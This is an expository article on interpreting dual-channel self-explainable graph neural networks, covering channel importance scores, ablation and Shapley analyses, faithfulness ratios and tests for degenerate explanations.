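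Even a complete list of ten runs is a small sample. If all ten models rely on the linear channel, the share of all possible runs that would do so could be as low as 69%, using a 95% confidence interval. If nine do, it could be as low as 56%. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) trained 100 networks per setting to estimate what share came close to the best accuracy. Estimates from 10 networks typically varied about three times as much as estimates from 100.

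The ten DC-GNN runs differed in both their random data splits and their random starting weights, so their spread reflects both effects. On the AIDS data with the added constant feature, run 10 did not rely mainly on the linear channel with either GSAT or SMGNN. The tenth split may have been unusual, but GSAT had two such runs and SMGNN had one, so an overlap would occur by chance one time in five. Training several models on the same split would separate the two effects.

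### Selected channels on the real datasets

For the five real datasets, Azzolin and colleagues published only labels, which the table below translates into channel names. "Varies" replaces their label "Mix", which means that different runs relied on different channels without losing performance.

| Dataset | GISST | GSAT | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | varies | linear | linear in 9 of 10 runs |
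| MUTAG | graph | graph | graph |
| BBBP | graph | graph in 9 of 10 runs | graph in 9 of 10 runs |
| Graph-SST2 | varies | linear | linear |
| MNIST75sp | graph | graph | graph |

The label "Mix" comes without counts, so a dataset where five runs chose each channel looks the same as one where eight runs agreed.

The results on AIDS are the clearest sign that the channel importance scores are not a property of the dataset. The three DC-GNNs had the same data and nearly the same F1 scores, yet GISST's selected channel varied between runs, GSAT always selected the linear channel, and SMGNN selected it in all but one run. In that run, SMGNN relied on the graph channel and performed just as well. Azzolin and colleagues explain this by noting that the graph channel can easily fit the task.

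On BBBP, the exceptions are one GSAT run and one SMGNN run that used both channels and performed worse, although Azzolin and colleagues do not say by how much. A check on validation data might have been enough to reject those two models, but it can't decide between the models on AIDS. There, someone who wants a readable rule could reasonably choose a run that relies on the linear channel, since it is just as accurate.

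On MUTAG, training led all thirty models to rely on the graph channel. The numbers of atoms may still be relevant to whether a molecule causes mutations, because the graph channel also receives the atom types and can count them.

### When both channels can solve the task

The disagreement on AIDS has a mathematical explanation. If both channels have learned to give the same output for every graph, the combining function receives the same number twice, and it makes no difference which copy it uses.

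In the three models below, the weights leaving the two channels follow the same pattern across the hidden units and differ only in size. The temperature $\tau$ is again 0.6.

| Norms (graph, linear) | Multipliers (graph, linear) | Total effective norm | Importance (graph, linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3.3 | 0.02, 1 | 3.32 | 0.02, 0.98 |
| 1.66, 1.66 | 1, 1 | 3.32 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 3.3, 1.0 | 1, 0.02 | 3.32 | 0.98, 0.02 |

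The hidden units receive the same values in all three models, so the predictions and classification error are also the same. The first and last models also have the same entropy penalty. The importance of the linear channel can therefore be 0.02, 0.50 or 0.98 without changing the predictions.

Real channels never match exactly, but two accurate channels give the same answer for almost every graph. Annealing helps keep the linear rule readable, but it also makes the channels even more alike by removing most differences in confidence.

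If the loss doesn't determine how importance is split between the channels, other parts of training do, such as the random starting weights or a difference in how fast the channels learn during the warm-up. Joint training can then increase one channel's early lead over the other. Azzolin and colleagues did not test which of these effects matters most.

The outcome can still be fairly consistent across runs. On RedBlueNodes, the linear channel received nearly all the importance on average, although plain GSAT can solve the task without it. Agreement between runs is good evidence that the training procedure favours a channel, but not that the task requires it.

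Statisticians have studied the same problem in models that add the output of a neural network to that of a linear model. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, writes the prediction as a sum and moves an amount $\xi$ from one part to the other:

$$\eta = \eta_{\text{linear}} + \eta_{\text{network}} = (\eta_{\text{linear}} - \xi) + (\eta_{\text{network}} + \xi).$$

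The linear part is *identifiable* if no non-zero $\xi$ leads to a different linear part with the same loss. Without further constraints, it usually isn't identifiable when the network receives the same features, because a flexible network can learn linear effects too.

A small example in *deepregression* (2021), which describes a software package for such models, shows how large the effect can be. The data are 1,000 points with $y = 2x$ plus random noise, and both the linear part and the network receive $x$. After training, the linear part had a weight of 0.91, less than half the true value, and the network had presumably learned the rest. An ordinary linear regression gave 2.01, and the combined model gave 2.00 once a constraint kept the network from learning linear effects. In an example from *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the network learned almost all of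 the linear effect.

In a DC-GNN, the problem affects the importance scores more than the linear weights. After the warm-up, the linear channel may contain a complete and correct rule even if the combining function later does not use it, so a good rule can occur with any importance score.

The general phenomenon is called the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where many different models fit the same data well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes that it is then unclear which model to interpret. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that common importance measures apply to only one of these models. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) addresses this by calculating a feature's importance across all good models.

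Experiments by Apicella and colleagues show how common this is. They separately varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They then took pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for the same input, and compared which features appeared most relevant to each. On three tabular datasets, different starting weights generally led to the least overlap in these features. On two image datasets, the three sources of randomness had more similar effects. They caution that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks work differently inside, and they did not test GNNs.

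*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for SE-GNNs, finding that models trained with different seeds gave inconsistent explanations. It traces this to redundancy, which arises when the training objective does too little to keep the explanations concise. A linear channel that repeats information already in the graph channel adds another kind of redundancy, between the channels instead of within the subgraph.

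The data limit how a model can split the task between the channels when one channel lacks information that the label depends on. On GOODMotif and TopoFeature, an accurate model has to use the graph channel. But either channel can count the red nodes on TopoFeature, and either can do the whole task on RedBlueNodes and AIDS.

A channel that carries no information can still have a high score. If its output is the same for every graph, the combining function can use it as a constant, which may be useful because the entropy layer in a DC-GNN has no bias. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a model that adds up contributions from features and structure. Constants can move between the contributions without changing any prediction, so the paper subtracts from each contribution its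 average over the training data.

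## Testing the scores by switching a channel off

Channel importance depends only on the weights of the combining function, so calculating it doesn't test whether a channel changes any prediction. An ablation tests this by switching off part of a trained model to see how the predictions change. Azzolin and colleagues ran an ablation on the three synthetic tasks by setting each channel's output to zero in turn.

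### Accuracy with one channel at zero

| Task | SE-GNN in the DC-GNN | Both channels on | Graph channel at zero | Linear channel at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | GSAT | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 50 ± 2 |
| RedBlueNodes | SMGNN | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 1 | 50 ± 2 |
| TopoFeature | GSAT | 100 ± 0 | 50 ± 0 | 60 ± 20 |
| TopoFeature | SMGNN | 100 ± 0 | 50 ± 0 | 50 ± 0 |
| GOODMotif | GSAT | 93 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | 93 ± 0 |
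| GOODMotif | SMGNN | 93 ± 0 | 34 ± 1 | 93 ± 0 |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on the two-class tasks and 33% on GOODMotif. On RedBlueNodes, the models lose at most one point when the graph channel is switched off, but drop to the level of guessing when the linear channel is. The reverse is true on GOODMotif. On TopoFeature, most models need both channels.

The scores therefore separated used channels from unused ones on three tasks with known answers. On RedBlueNodes, the linear channel gives the right answer for practically every test graph without the graph channel. This rules out the possibility that the graph channel was contributing its own prediction, which the score of 0.98 had not done.

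Azzolin and colleagues report no ablation for the five real datasets, so their channel labels for those datasets are based only on the scores.

GSAT's accuracy of 60 ± 20 on TopoFeature without the linear channel probably combines results from two kinds of model. If no run falls below 50%, ten accuracies that average 60% can have a standard deviation of at most 20, and only when two runs are at 100% and eight are at 50%. Allowing for rounding, about two of the ten models must have kept nearly all their accuracy without the linear channel. Their graph channels had apparently learned to count red nodes as well as detect the cycle. The published label for GSAT on this task, "Both", fits the other eight. Azzolin and colleagues don't list the scores for each run, so we can't check whether these two models gave their graph channels an unusually high importance.

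### Importance is not a share of the decision

SMGNN's average scores on TopoFeature are 0.31 for the graph channel and 0.69 for the linear channel. Setting either channel to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, so by this test the two matter equally. The scores therefore don't show that the linear channel makes about two thirds of the decision.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, gives the same answer. It averages what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join, and *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) gives the formula for any number of them. With two channels, it reduces to

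$$\phi_{\text{graph}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{graph}) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{linear})\big],$$

where $v$ is the accuracy when only the named channels are on. In an ideal AND task, the answer is "yes" only if both channels say so. If half the graphs are positive, $v$ is 100 with both channels on and 50 in every other case. The graph channel's value is then $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 50 = 25$ points. The linear channel's is the same, so each gets half of the 50-point gain, whatever the norms of their weights.

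We can do this calculation for all the published ablations if we assume that a model with both channels set to zero does no better than guessing. This assumption is safe because the combining function would receive the same input for every graph.

| Task and SE-GNN | Importance (graph, linear) | Shapley share (graph, linear) |
|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes, GSAT | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| RedBlueNodes, SMGNN | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.01, 0.99 |
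| TopoFeature, GSAT | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| TopoFeature, SMGNN | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| GOODMotif, either | above 0.99, below 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 |

The two measures agree closely when the model relies on only one channel. They differ more when both channels contribute, and for GSAT on TopoFeature they even disagree about which channel matters more. The Shapley share of 0.60 is an average that probably doesn't describe any single model. For example, eight models with a share of 0.5 and two with a share of 1 would produce it.

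### A high score for a nearly constant channel

Scores and influence can differ much more than this in principle, because the importance formula ignores how much a channel's output varies. Suppose channel A outputs between 0.98 and 1.00 for every graph, and the weights leaving it have a norm of 3. Channel B outputs 0.05 for half the graphs and 0.95 for the other half, and its norm is 2. At $\tau = 0.6$, A has an importance of

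$$\frac{e^{3/0.6}}{e^{3/0.6} + e^{2/0.6}} \approx 0.84,$$

which leaves 0.16 for B. B's multiplier is 0.19, so its effective norm is about 0.38.

As A goes from its lowest output to its highest, the inputs of the hidden units change by a total of $3 \cdot 0.02 = 0.06$. For B, the total change is $0.38 \cdot 0.90 \approx 0.34$, nearly six times as much. Suppose the rest of the combining function outputs "yes" whenever $3A + 0.38B \ge 3.16$. Then B determines every prediction, because for any value of A in its narrow range, the left-hand side is at most 3.02 when B is low and at least 3.30 when B is high.

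Such a channel could supply the bias that the entropy layer lacks. For example, a hidden unit that computes $0.38B - 0.19A$ is positive only when B is above about 0.5, and A merely sets that threshold. Azzolin and colleagues do not report this in a trained DC-GNN. They describe only the first layer as having no bias, so the later layers may be able to set thresholds without a channel.

Still, the example is a reason to look at a histogram of each channel's outputs before interpreting its score. If the outputs are nearly the same for all graphs, the channel can't explain why the model treats those graphs differently.

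### What to put in a channel's place

Setting A to zero in this example would seem to confirm its high score, because the sum could never exceed 0.36. The model would answer "no" for every graph, and accuracy would fall to 50%. But setting A to its average of 0.99 instead would not change any predictions.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model performs worse when a component is ablated. *Deletion* removes information the model needed about the input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the drop in performance caused by deletion measures what the component contributed.

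The distinction matters for a DC-GNN because its channels end in a sigmoid. If high outputs from the graph channel stand for "yes", an output of zero is a firm "no" rather than an absence of information. On TopoFeature, zero would then mean that the graph has no cycle.

There are several alternatives to zero:

- **The mean.** The channel always outputs its average over a set of graphs. This is less extreme than zero, but after annealing most outputs lie near 0 or 1, so the combining function may rarely have received a value like 0.5.
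- **Shuffled values.** Each graph gets the channel's output for another graph picked at random, which Li and Janson call resample ablation. Every value is realistic, but the pairs may not be. On RedBlueNodes, two accurate channels nearly always agree, and after shuffling they would contradict each other on about half the graphs.
- **The best constant.** Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage. They prove that no other replacement unrelated to the input can give a smaller loss, so any extra damage from another replacement must be spoofing.

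The choice can change the result completely. The table below gives the accuracy after replacing channel A in three constructed models, each 100% accurate with both channels on. The near-constant model is the one described above. In the AND model, half the graphs get a "yes" from both channels, and the rest are split equally between "only A", "only B" and "neither". In the OR model, both channels always give the correct answer, the classes are equally common, and the final answer is "yes" if at least one channel gives a "yes".

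| Replacement for A | AND | OR | Near-constant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Mean | 83 or 50 | 50 or 100 | 100 |
| Shuffled values | 72 | 75 | 100 |
| Best constant | 83 | 100 | 100 |

In the first two models, the mean can give two different results because the combining function may treat its value (0.67 for AND, 0.50 for OR) as either a "yes" or a "no".

In the AND model, zero is the worst constant and 1 is the best. With 1, the model follows B and is wrong only on the sixth of the graphs where B alone is "yes". So about 33 of the 50 points lost with zero are due to spoofing. The fall to 50% on TopoFeature needs the same caution. It shows that a "no" from either channel is enough to block a positive prediction in most of the models, but not that the information in each channel accounts for 50 points. The red-node thresholds are better evidence that the linear channel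 contributes something specific.

Experiments on language models suggest that spoofing is often the larger effect. Li and Janson ablated components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, while it completed sentences with the right name. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 33% of the loss with the mean, 18% of the loss with resampling and 11% of the loss with zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero too aggressive, because the reduced models needed to keep more components to perform well. The exact ratios may not carry over to a combining function with two inputs.

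Finding the best constant is easy in a DC-GNN. Li and Janson needed gradient descent because a language model's components output long vectors. In a two-class DC-GNN, each channel outputs a single number. If the other channel's outputs are stored, trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 takes 101 passes through the small combining function.

The full sweep is more informative than its best point. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to its input. Sweeping the linear channel's output with the graph channel held fixed shows where the final answer flips. For the first TopoFeature seed, the linear channel's sharpened output is 0.20 for one red node and 0.83 for two. On graphs that contain the cycle, a flip between those values would confirm the rule "at least two red nodes",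 while a flip at 0.9 would reveal leakage.

### Redundant channels

In the OR model, setting either A or B to zero leaves accuracy at 100%, but setting both to zero lowers it to 50%. Someone who tested the channels only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

A complete test of two channels therefore has four conditions:

| Model | Both on | A at zero | B at zero | Both at zero | Interaction |
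|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B used | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| AND | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | +50 |
| OR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | −50 |

The last column compares what the channels gain together with what they gain separately:

$$I = \big[v(AB) - v(\text{none})\big] - \big[v(A) - v(\text{none})\big] - \big[v(B) - v(\text{none})\big].$$

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes this difference as the added value of cooperation. The Shapley value can't replace it, because each channel gets 25 points in both the AND and OR models, while the interaction differs between them. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) explains that we should expect a positive value when players are effective only together and a negative one when each is effective alone.

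However, the sign also depends on the replacement, so an interaction is only meaningful if the replacement is stated with it. In the AND model, using the best constants instead of zeros raises the accuracy with one channel to 83%, and the interaction becomes $50 - 33 - 33 \approx -17$. It changes because A and B agree on two thirds of the graphs, so each carries part of the other's information.

Redundancy of this kind is common in larger networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2-small, where three attention heads help the model pick the right name. The model prefers that name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong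 and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component test on the intact model.

A DC-GNN is simpler in this respect because neither channel receives the other's output. Switching one off can't change what the other computes, so only the combining function can compensate. Testing every combination of two channels also takes only the four conditions above, whereas Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, had to lesion a small game-playing network exhaustively to compare single with simultaneous damage.

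*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) raises the question of whether a component is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if the model fully recovers from losing it. For a DC-GNN, the answer depends on why someone is asking. In the OR model, the graph channel affects the final computation, so calling it unused would be wrong. But a user who wants a readable model can switch the channel off without reducing the model's performance.

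The published ablations show little redundancy between the channels on RedBlueNodes. Removing the linear channel reduced accuracy to 50%, even though plain GSAT can solve the task, so the graph channel did not compensate for the loss. The joint test would be most useful on AIDS, which either channel can solve alone.

### Counting changed predictions

Switching a channel off can change predictions without changing accuracy, because new errors may cancel out corrected ones. On GOODMotif, the models are 93% accurate with and without the linear channel. If the two sets of errors did not overlap, the predictions would differ for 14% of the graphs.

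It is more direct to count the graphs whose prediction stays the same. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, do this for image classifiers that combine named concepts, such as "grey hair", with an opaque sidechannel. Their terms are the reverse of those for a DC-GNN, where the opaque part is the graph channel and the added side channel is the readable one. They define the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) as

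$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{1}[y_x = \bar y_x]\big],$$

where $y_x$ is the normal prediction for input $x$, and $\bar y_x$ is the prediction after replacing the opaque channel's output with something unrelated to $x$. A score of 1 means that the opaque channel never changes the answer.

Debot and Marra replace the sidechannel using the distribution of its values over the training data. When the sidechannel is a long vector, they use only the average of those values (mean ablation). When they also train with a penalty on disagreement between the two predictions, they use a learned replacement.

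For a model that is always right, the SIS equals its accuracy after the ablation. With zero as the replacement, the published figures therefore give an SIS of 99 to 100% on RedBlueNodes and 50% on TopoFeature. Calculating the SIS requires no labels, so a user can also do it on the graphs a model receives in practice.

A high SIS can be misleading when one class is much more common than the other. If a DC-GNN predicts "no" for 90% of the graphs, an ablated version that always predicts "no" has an SIS of 90%, even if the linear channel contributes nothing. The right baseline is the share of the most common prediction, and reporting the agreement separately for each predicted class also helps.

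Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on their sidechannels. They did so even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts contained all the necessary information and some of the models were flexible enough to use it. A linear channel that can solve a task alone therefore does not guarantee a high SIS, although the DC-GNNs on RedBlueNodes did reach a high SIS.

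A count on a test set only estimates the SIS for new data. Debot and Marra bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{SIS}} - \mathrm{SIS}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{SIS}}$ is the share of unchanged predictions among $n$ test cases. For a 95% interval, the right-hand side has to be 0.05, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

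The paper's example mistakenly gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for an estimate of 60% from 1,000 cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 points, so the interval should be 55.7% to 64.3%. With a margin of 2 points, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.90, so the bound guarantees only 10% confidence. The usual normal approximation is less cautious but still gives a margin of 3 points.

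| Test graphs | 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points |
| 200 | 9.6 points |
| 500 | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points |

A margin of 2 percentage points requires about 4,600 graphs, more than many graph datasets contain. But the bound is wider than necessary when almost no predictions change, which is the most important case for claiming that the linear rule determines the predictions. If none of 1,000 predictions change, an exact binomial calculation shows with 95% confidence that the true rate of change is below 0.3%.

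Both calculations assume that the test graphs are independent and come from the same distribution as the new graphs. They also apply to only one trained model, so each seed needs its own count. An SIS measured on graphs of up to 100 nodes is weak evidence of the SIS on graphs of 250, because the combining function may receive pairs of outputs that were rare in the smaller graphs.

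## Judging the explanation that the graph channel gives

The DC-GNNs that Azzolin and colleagues trained on MUTAG, MNIST75sp and GOODMotif relied on the graph channel. The user of such a model has no rule to read, only the explanation subgraph. Switching off a whole channel does not test whether that subgraph contains what the model used.

### Sparser edge scores on TopoFeature

The linear channel can improve the subgraph by taking over part of the task. Azzolin and colleagues plotted explanations of the same TopoFeature graphs for plain SMGNN and for the DC-GNN built on it. Plain SMGNN scored the edges of the cycle much higher than the rest, but its explanations did not mark the red nodes as relevant. A positive label requires both the cycle and two red nodes, so a user would have missed half of the rule.

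In the DC-GNN, where the linear channel counts the red nodes, most scores outside the cycle fell towards zero, so the explanation consisted mainly of the cycle. With GSAT as the graph channel, the edge scores became sparser in the same way.

The two SMGNN models need different cut-offs. Azzolin and colleagues drew edges scoring at least 0.8 for the plain model and at least 0.2 for the DC-GNN, because the DC-GNN's non-zero scores clustered around 0.38. A cut-off of 0.8 would have hidden almost all of the DC-GNN's explanation, so a histogram of the scores is worth checking for each trained model. The plotted graphs come from a single seed and illustrate the change rather than measure it.

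### Comparing an explanation with a shuffled one

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found that SE-GNNs do not guarantee faithful explanations, and that the usual measures of faithfulness lack a natural reference point. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, measured GSAT's faithfulness on two synthetic datasets, where a higher score is better. GSAT scored 61 on Motif2, with 92% accuracy, and 35 on BaMS, with 100% accuracy. Without a reference point, we can't tell from either faithfulness score whether the explanation is any better than a random choice of edges.

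For the DC-GNNs, Azzolin and colleagues followed the 2023 study and used a random choice as the reference. They shuffled the edge scores before the classifier received them, measured faithfulness again and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{Faith}(\text{shuffled explanation})}{\mathrm{Faith}(\text{original explanation})}.$$

A lower ratio is better. A ratio near 0 means that the original explanation is far more faithful than a shuffled one, and a ratio of 1 means that it is no more faithful. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the plain SE-GNN and the number after it is for the DC-GNN.

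| Task | GSAT | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|
| TopoFeature | 0.42 ± 0.10 → 0.39 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.28 → 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| GOODMotif | 0.78 ± 0.08 → 0.69 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.00 → 1.00 ± 0.00 |

The result for SMGNN on TopoFeature is the most convincing, and it fits the plots. For GSAT, the average shows no clear improvement and the spread is huge, but the effect varies with the number of edges deleted. Azzolin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting edges amounting to 1%, 5% or 10% of the graph's size. The DC-GNN had a higher ratio than plain GSAT at 1% (1.00 against 0.50), but a lower one at 5% (0.05 against 0.27) and 10% (0.12 against 0.48).

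The published spreads of 0.10 and 0.43 are the standard deviations of these two sets of three numbers, so they measure how much the ratio varies with the budget. We don't know how much it varies between training runs. If the spreads for SMGNN were calculated the same way, its improvement on TopoFeature holds at every budget, because three numbers with those averages and spreads can't go below about 0.25 for the plain model or above about 0.10 for the DC-GNN.

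Azzolin and colleagues suspect that a 1% budget is too small for GSAT. In a graph with 100 edges, it removes only one edge, which may not be enough to change the prediction whichever explanation is tested. Without that budget, the average ratio is about 0.38 for plain GSAT and 0.09 for the DC-GNN. This is a large improvement, but it depends on excluding a budget after seeing its result.

On GOODMotif, the linear channel cannot do any part of the task, so the ratios barely change, as expected. Their values are more worrying, because the DC-GNN with SMGNN depends entirely on its graph channel here, yet its explanation subgraphs are no more faithful than shuffled ones. A model can therefore put full weight on its graph channel and still give a subgraph that is useless as an explanation.

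Azzolin and colleagues do not explain the ratio of 1.00. If SMGNN gave nearly every edge the same score, shuffling would change nothing. The readout may also contribute, since on GOODMotif the classifier takes a plain average over all nodes instead of weighting them by their edge scores. In 2025 tests by Azzolin and colleagues, a weighted readout improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases, but for GSAT on Motif2 it rose only from 61 to 63. Forcing the scores of unselected edges to exactly zero was riskier, and cut GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness to 24, probably because exact zeros are hard to train with.

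### Optimal models with meaningless explanations

A subgraph can matter a great deal to the classifier and still omit everything that determined the label. An earlier example described an extractor that counts red and blue nodes and then selects a violet or a green node as a signal. In their 2026 paper, Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations *degenerate* and prove that they are possible under four conditions:

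- Each graph has one correct label, fixed by some rule.
- There is an *anchor set*, which contains one node for each class, and all of these nodes appear in every graph.
- The extractor is hard, so each node is either selected or not.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

The extractor can then determine the label from the whole graph and select the anchor node for that class, so the classifier only has to recognise that node. This arrangement reaches the lowest possible expected loss with GSAT, SMGNN and three other SE-GNNs.

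The penalty on the scores even favours it. In GSAT, with scores on nodes, every selected node adds $\ln(1/r)$ to the penalty, which is 0.69 for a baseline of $r = 0.5$. In a graph with 30 red and 29 blue nodes, an explanation that showed all the coloured nodes would add 40.9, while one that showed only the violet or green node would add 0.69. The same problem can arise in a motif task if the graphs contain an anchor set, since a cycle of five nodes adds five times as much to the penalty as one anchor node.

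The choice of anchor node is also arbitrary. If we swap green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier, every prediction stays the same, but each explanation now stands for the opposite label. A user comparing the two models would see the same node given as the reason for "more blue" in one and "not more blue" in the other.

Ordinary data can contain anchor nodes, such as background regions in images or punctuation in sentences. Azzolin and colleagues also extend the result to groups of nodes that don't all appear in every graph. But the theorem shows only that degenerate solutions exist, so experiments are needed to test whether training produces them.

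### Adding parts of the graph back

Most faithfulness metrics test only one kind of change, and a degenerate explanation can pass that test. Deleting edges never shows that the green or violet node is a degenerate explanation, because the numbers of red and blue nodes stay the same. Deleting everything outside the explanation doesn't show this for the green node either. With no red or blue nodes left, the counts are tied, and the model selects green again because it does so whenever there are not more blue nodes than red. Testing necessity doesn't detect the problem either, because the classifier does depend on the selected node.

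Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation $R$ and tries different selections of everything else:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(G), g(G')\big).$$

$d$ measures how far apart two predictions are. If $d$ is 1 for different labels and 0 otherwise, a single $G'$ with a different label is enough to reject the explanation. An explanation that passes for every $G'$ contains a prime implicant.

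Suppose a graph has three blue nodes, two red, one green and one violet. The label is "more blue" and the explanation is the violet node. If we keep the green and violet nodes, there are 32 ways to keep or drop the other five. In 16 of them there are at least as many red nodes as blue, so the label changes. A few random draws will almost certainly include one of these.

Someone who controls the training can also plant degenerate explanations, and Azzolin and colleagues tested the metrics on models trained this way. All of these explanations are known to be unfaithful, so a good metric should reject as many as possible. The table gives the percentage rejected, as a range over three SE-GNNs: GSAT, SMGNN and DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes. RBGV is the red, blue, green and violet task, MNISTsp contains digit images represented as graphs, and SST2P is a version of Graph-SST2 in which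 every sentence has one comma and one full stop.

| Dataset | Delete everything outside | Delete random edges outside | Swap in the outside of another graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| SST2P | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

EST is the only one of these metrics whose rejection rate never comes close to zero. It still fails to reject about half of the explanations on RBGV and SST2P, so a pass is weak evidence. This is partly because each metric had only 50 tries per graph. If 1% of the possible selections would change the label, 50 random draws miss all of them 61% of the time. With a larger budget, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other metrics levelled off at around 17% or did not benefit.

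A rejection can also be wrong. Deleting half the atoms of a molecule produces a graph unlike anything in the training data, and the label may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

### Degenerate explanations without manipulation

The same problem arose when Azzolin and colleagues trained the models normally, with settings that encourage small explanations. The table lists the main cases, and its two rejection columns give percentages of explanations.

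| Model and dataset | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST | Rejected by deleting random edges | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, RBGV | 98.9 | 86.8 | 77.6 | green and violet nodes |
| DIR, RBGV | 98.0 | 70.2 | 30.3 | green and violet nodes |
| SMGNN, MNISTsp | 86.8 | 99.5 | 95.5 | background |
| GSAT, MNISTsp | 94.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 | the digit |
| SMGNN, MUTAG | 77.9 | 75.2 | 50.3 | single atoms |
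| GSAT, MUTAG | 80.6 | 64.5 | 36.8 | single atoms |
| DIR, SST2P | 82.5 | 49.5 | 14.4 | punctuation and stop words |
| SMGNN, SST2P | 83.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 | emotional words |
| GSAT, SST2P | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |

The RBGV results are the clearest, because the green and violet nodes cannot carry information about the label. The MUTAG results are less certain. Single atoms are weak evidence of whether a molecule causes mutations, but some of the rejections there may be false alarms.

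Whether an SE-GNN's explanations are reliable depends on the dataset and the model's settings. SMGNN highlighted the background of digit images but the right kind of words in sentences. GSAT found the digits, but EST rejected most of its explanations on MUTAG. The theorem doesn't cover DIR, but DIR also produced degenerate explanations on RBGV when Azzolin and colleagues set it to keep only 1% of the nodes instead of 50%. Its accuracy fell by only two points, so the problem was hard to detect from accuracy.

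The last row shows a different weakness. An explanation that contains the whole graph always passes EST, because there is nothing left to add or remove. EST detects missing information but not redundant information, so it makes sense to report the explanation's size next to the result.

These experiments used plain SE-GNNs, not DC-GNNs. But the DC-GNNs that relied entirely on their graph channel for MUTAG and for digit images used GSAT or SMGNN as that channel. A user of such a model should run EST before drawing chemical conclusions from a highlighted atom.

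### Metrics that rank models differently

Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they are computed using the same kind of change to the graph. Azzolin and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for some models and graphs, choosing different changes can shift the sufficiency or necessity score of the same explanation by the metric's entire range. They also compared GSAT with LECI and CIGA, two SE-GNN-like models for shifted data. The table shows sufficiency scores on Motif2 (higher is better).

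| Test graphs | Changes outside the explanation | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | swap with another graph, delete edges | 81 ± 3 | 78 ± 1 | 65 ± 7 |
| Like the training data | delete edges only | 82 ± 3 | 84 ± 2 | 73 ± 6 |
| Shifted | swap with another graph, delete edges | 83 ± 6 | 76 ± 2 | 85 ± 9 |
| Shifted | delete edges only | 88 ± 6 | 79 ± 3 | 86 ± 3 |

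The models rank differently in each row. Many of the gaps between them are within the spreads, so the experiment is better evidence that small differences in faithfulness mean little than that any one model is best. CIGA's rise from clearly last to nominally first is harder to dismiss.

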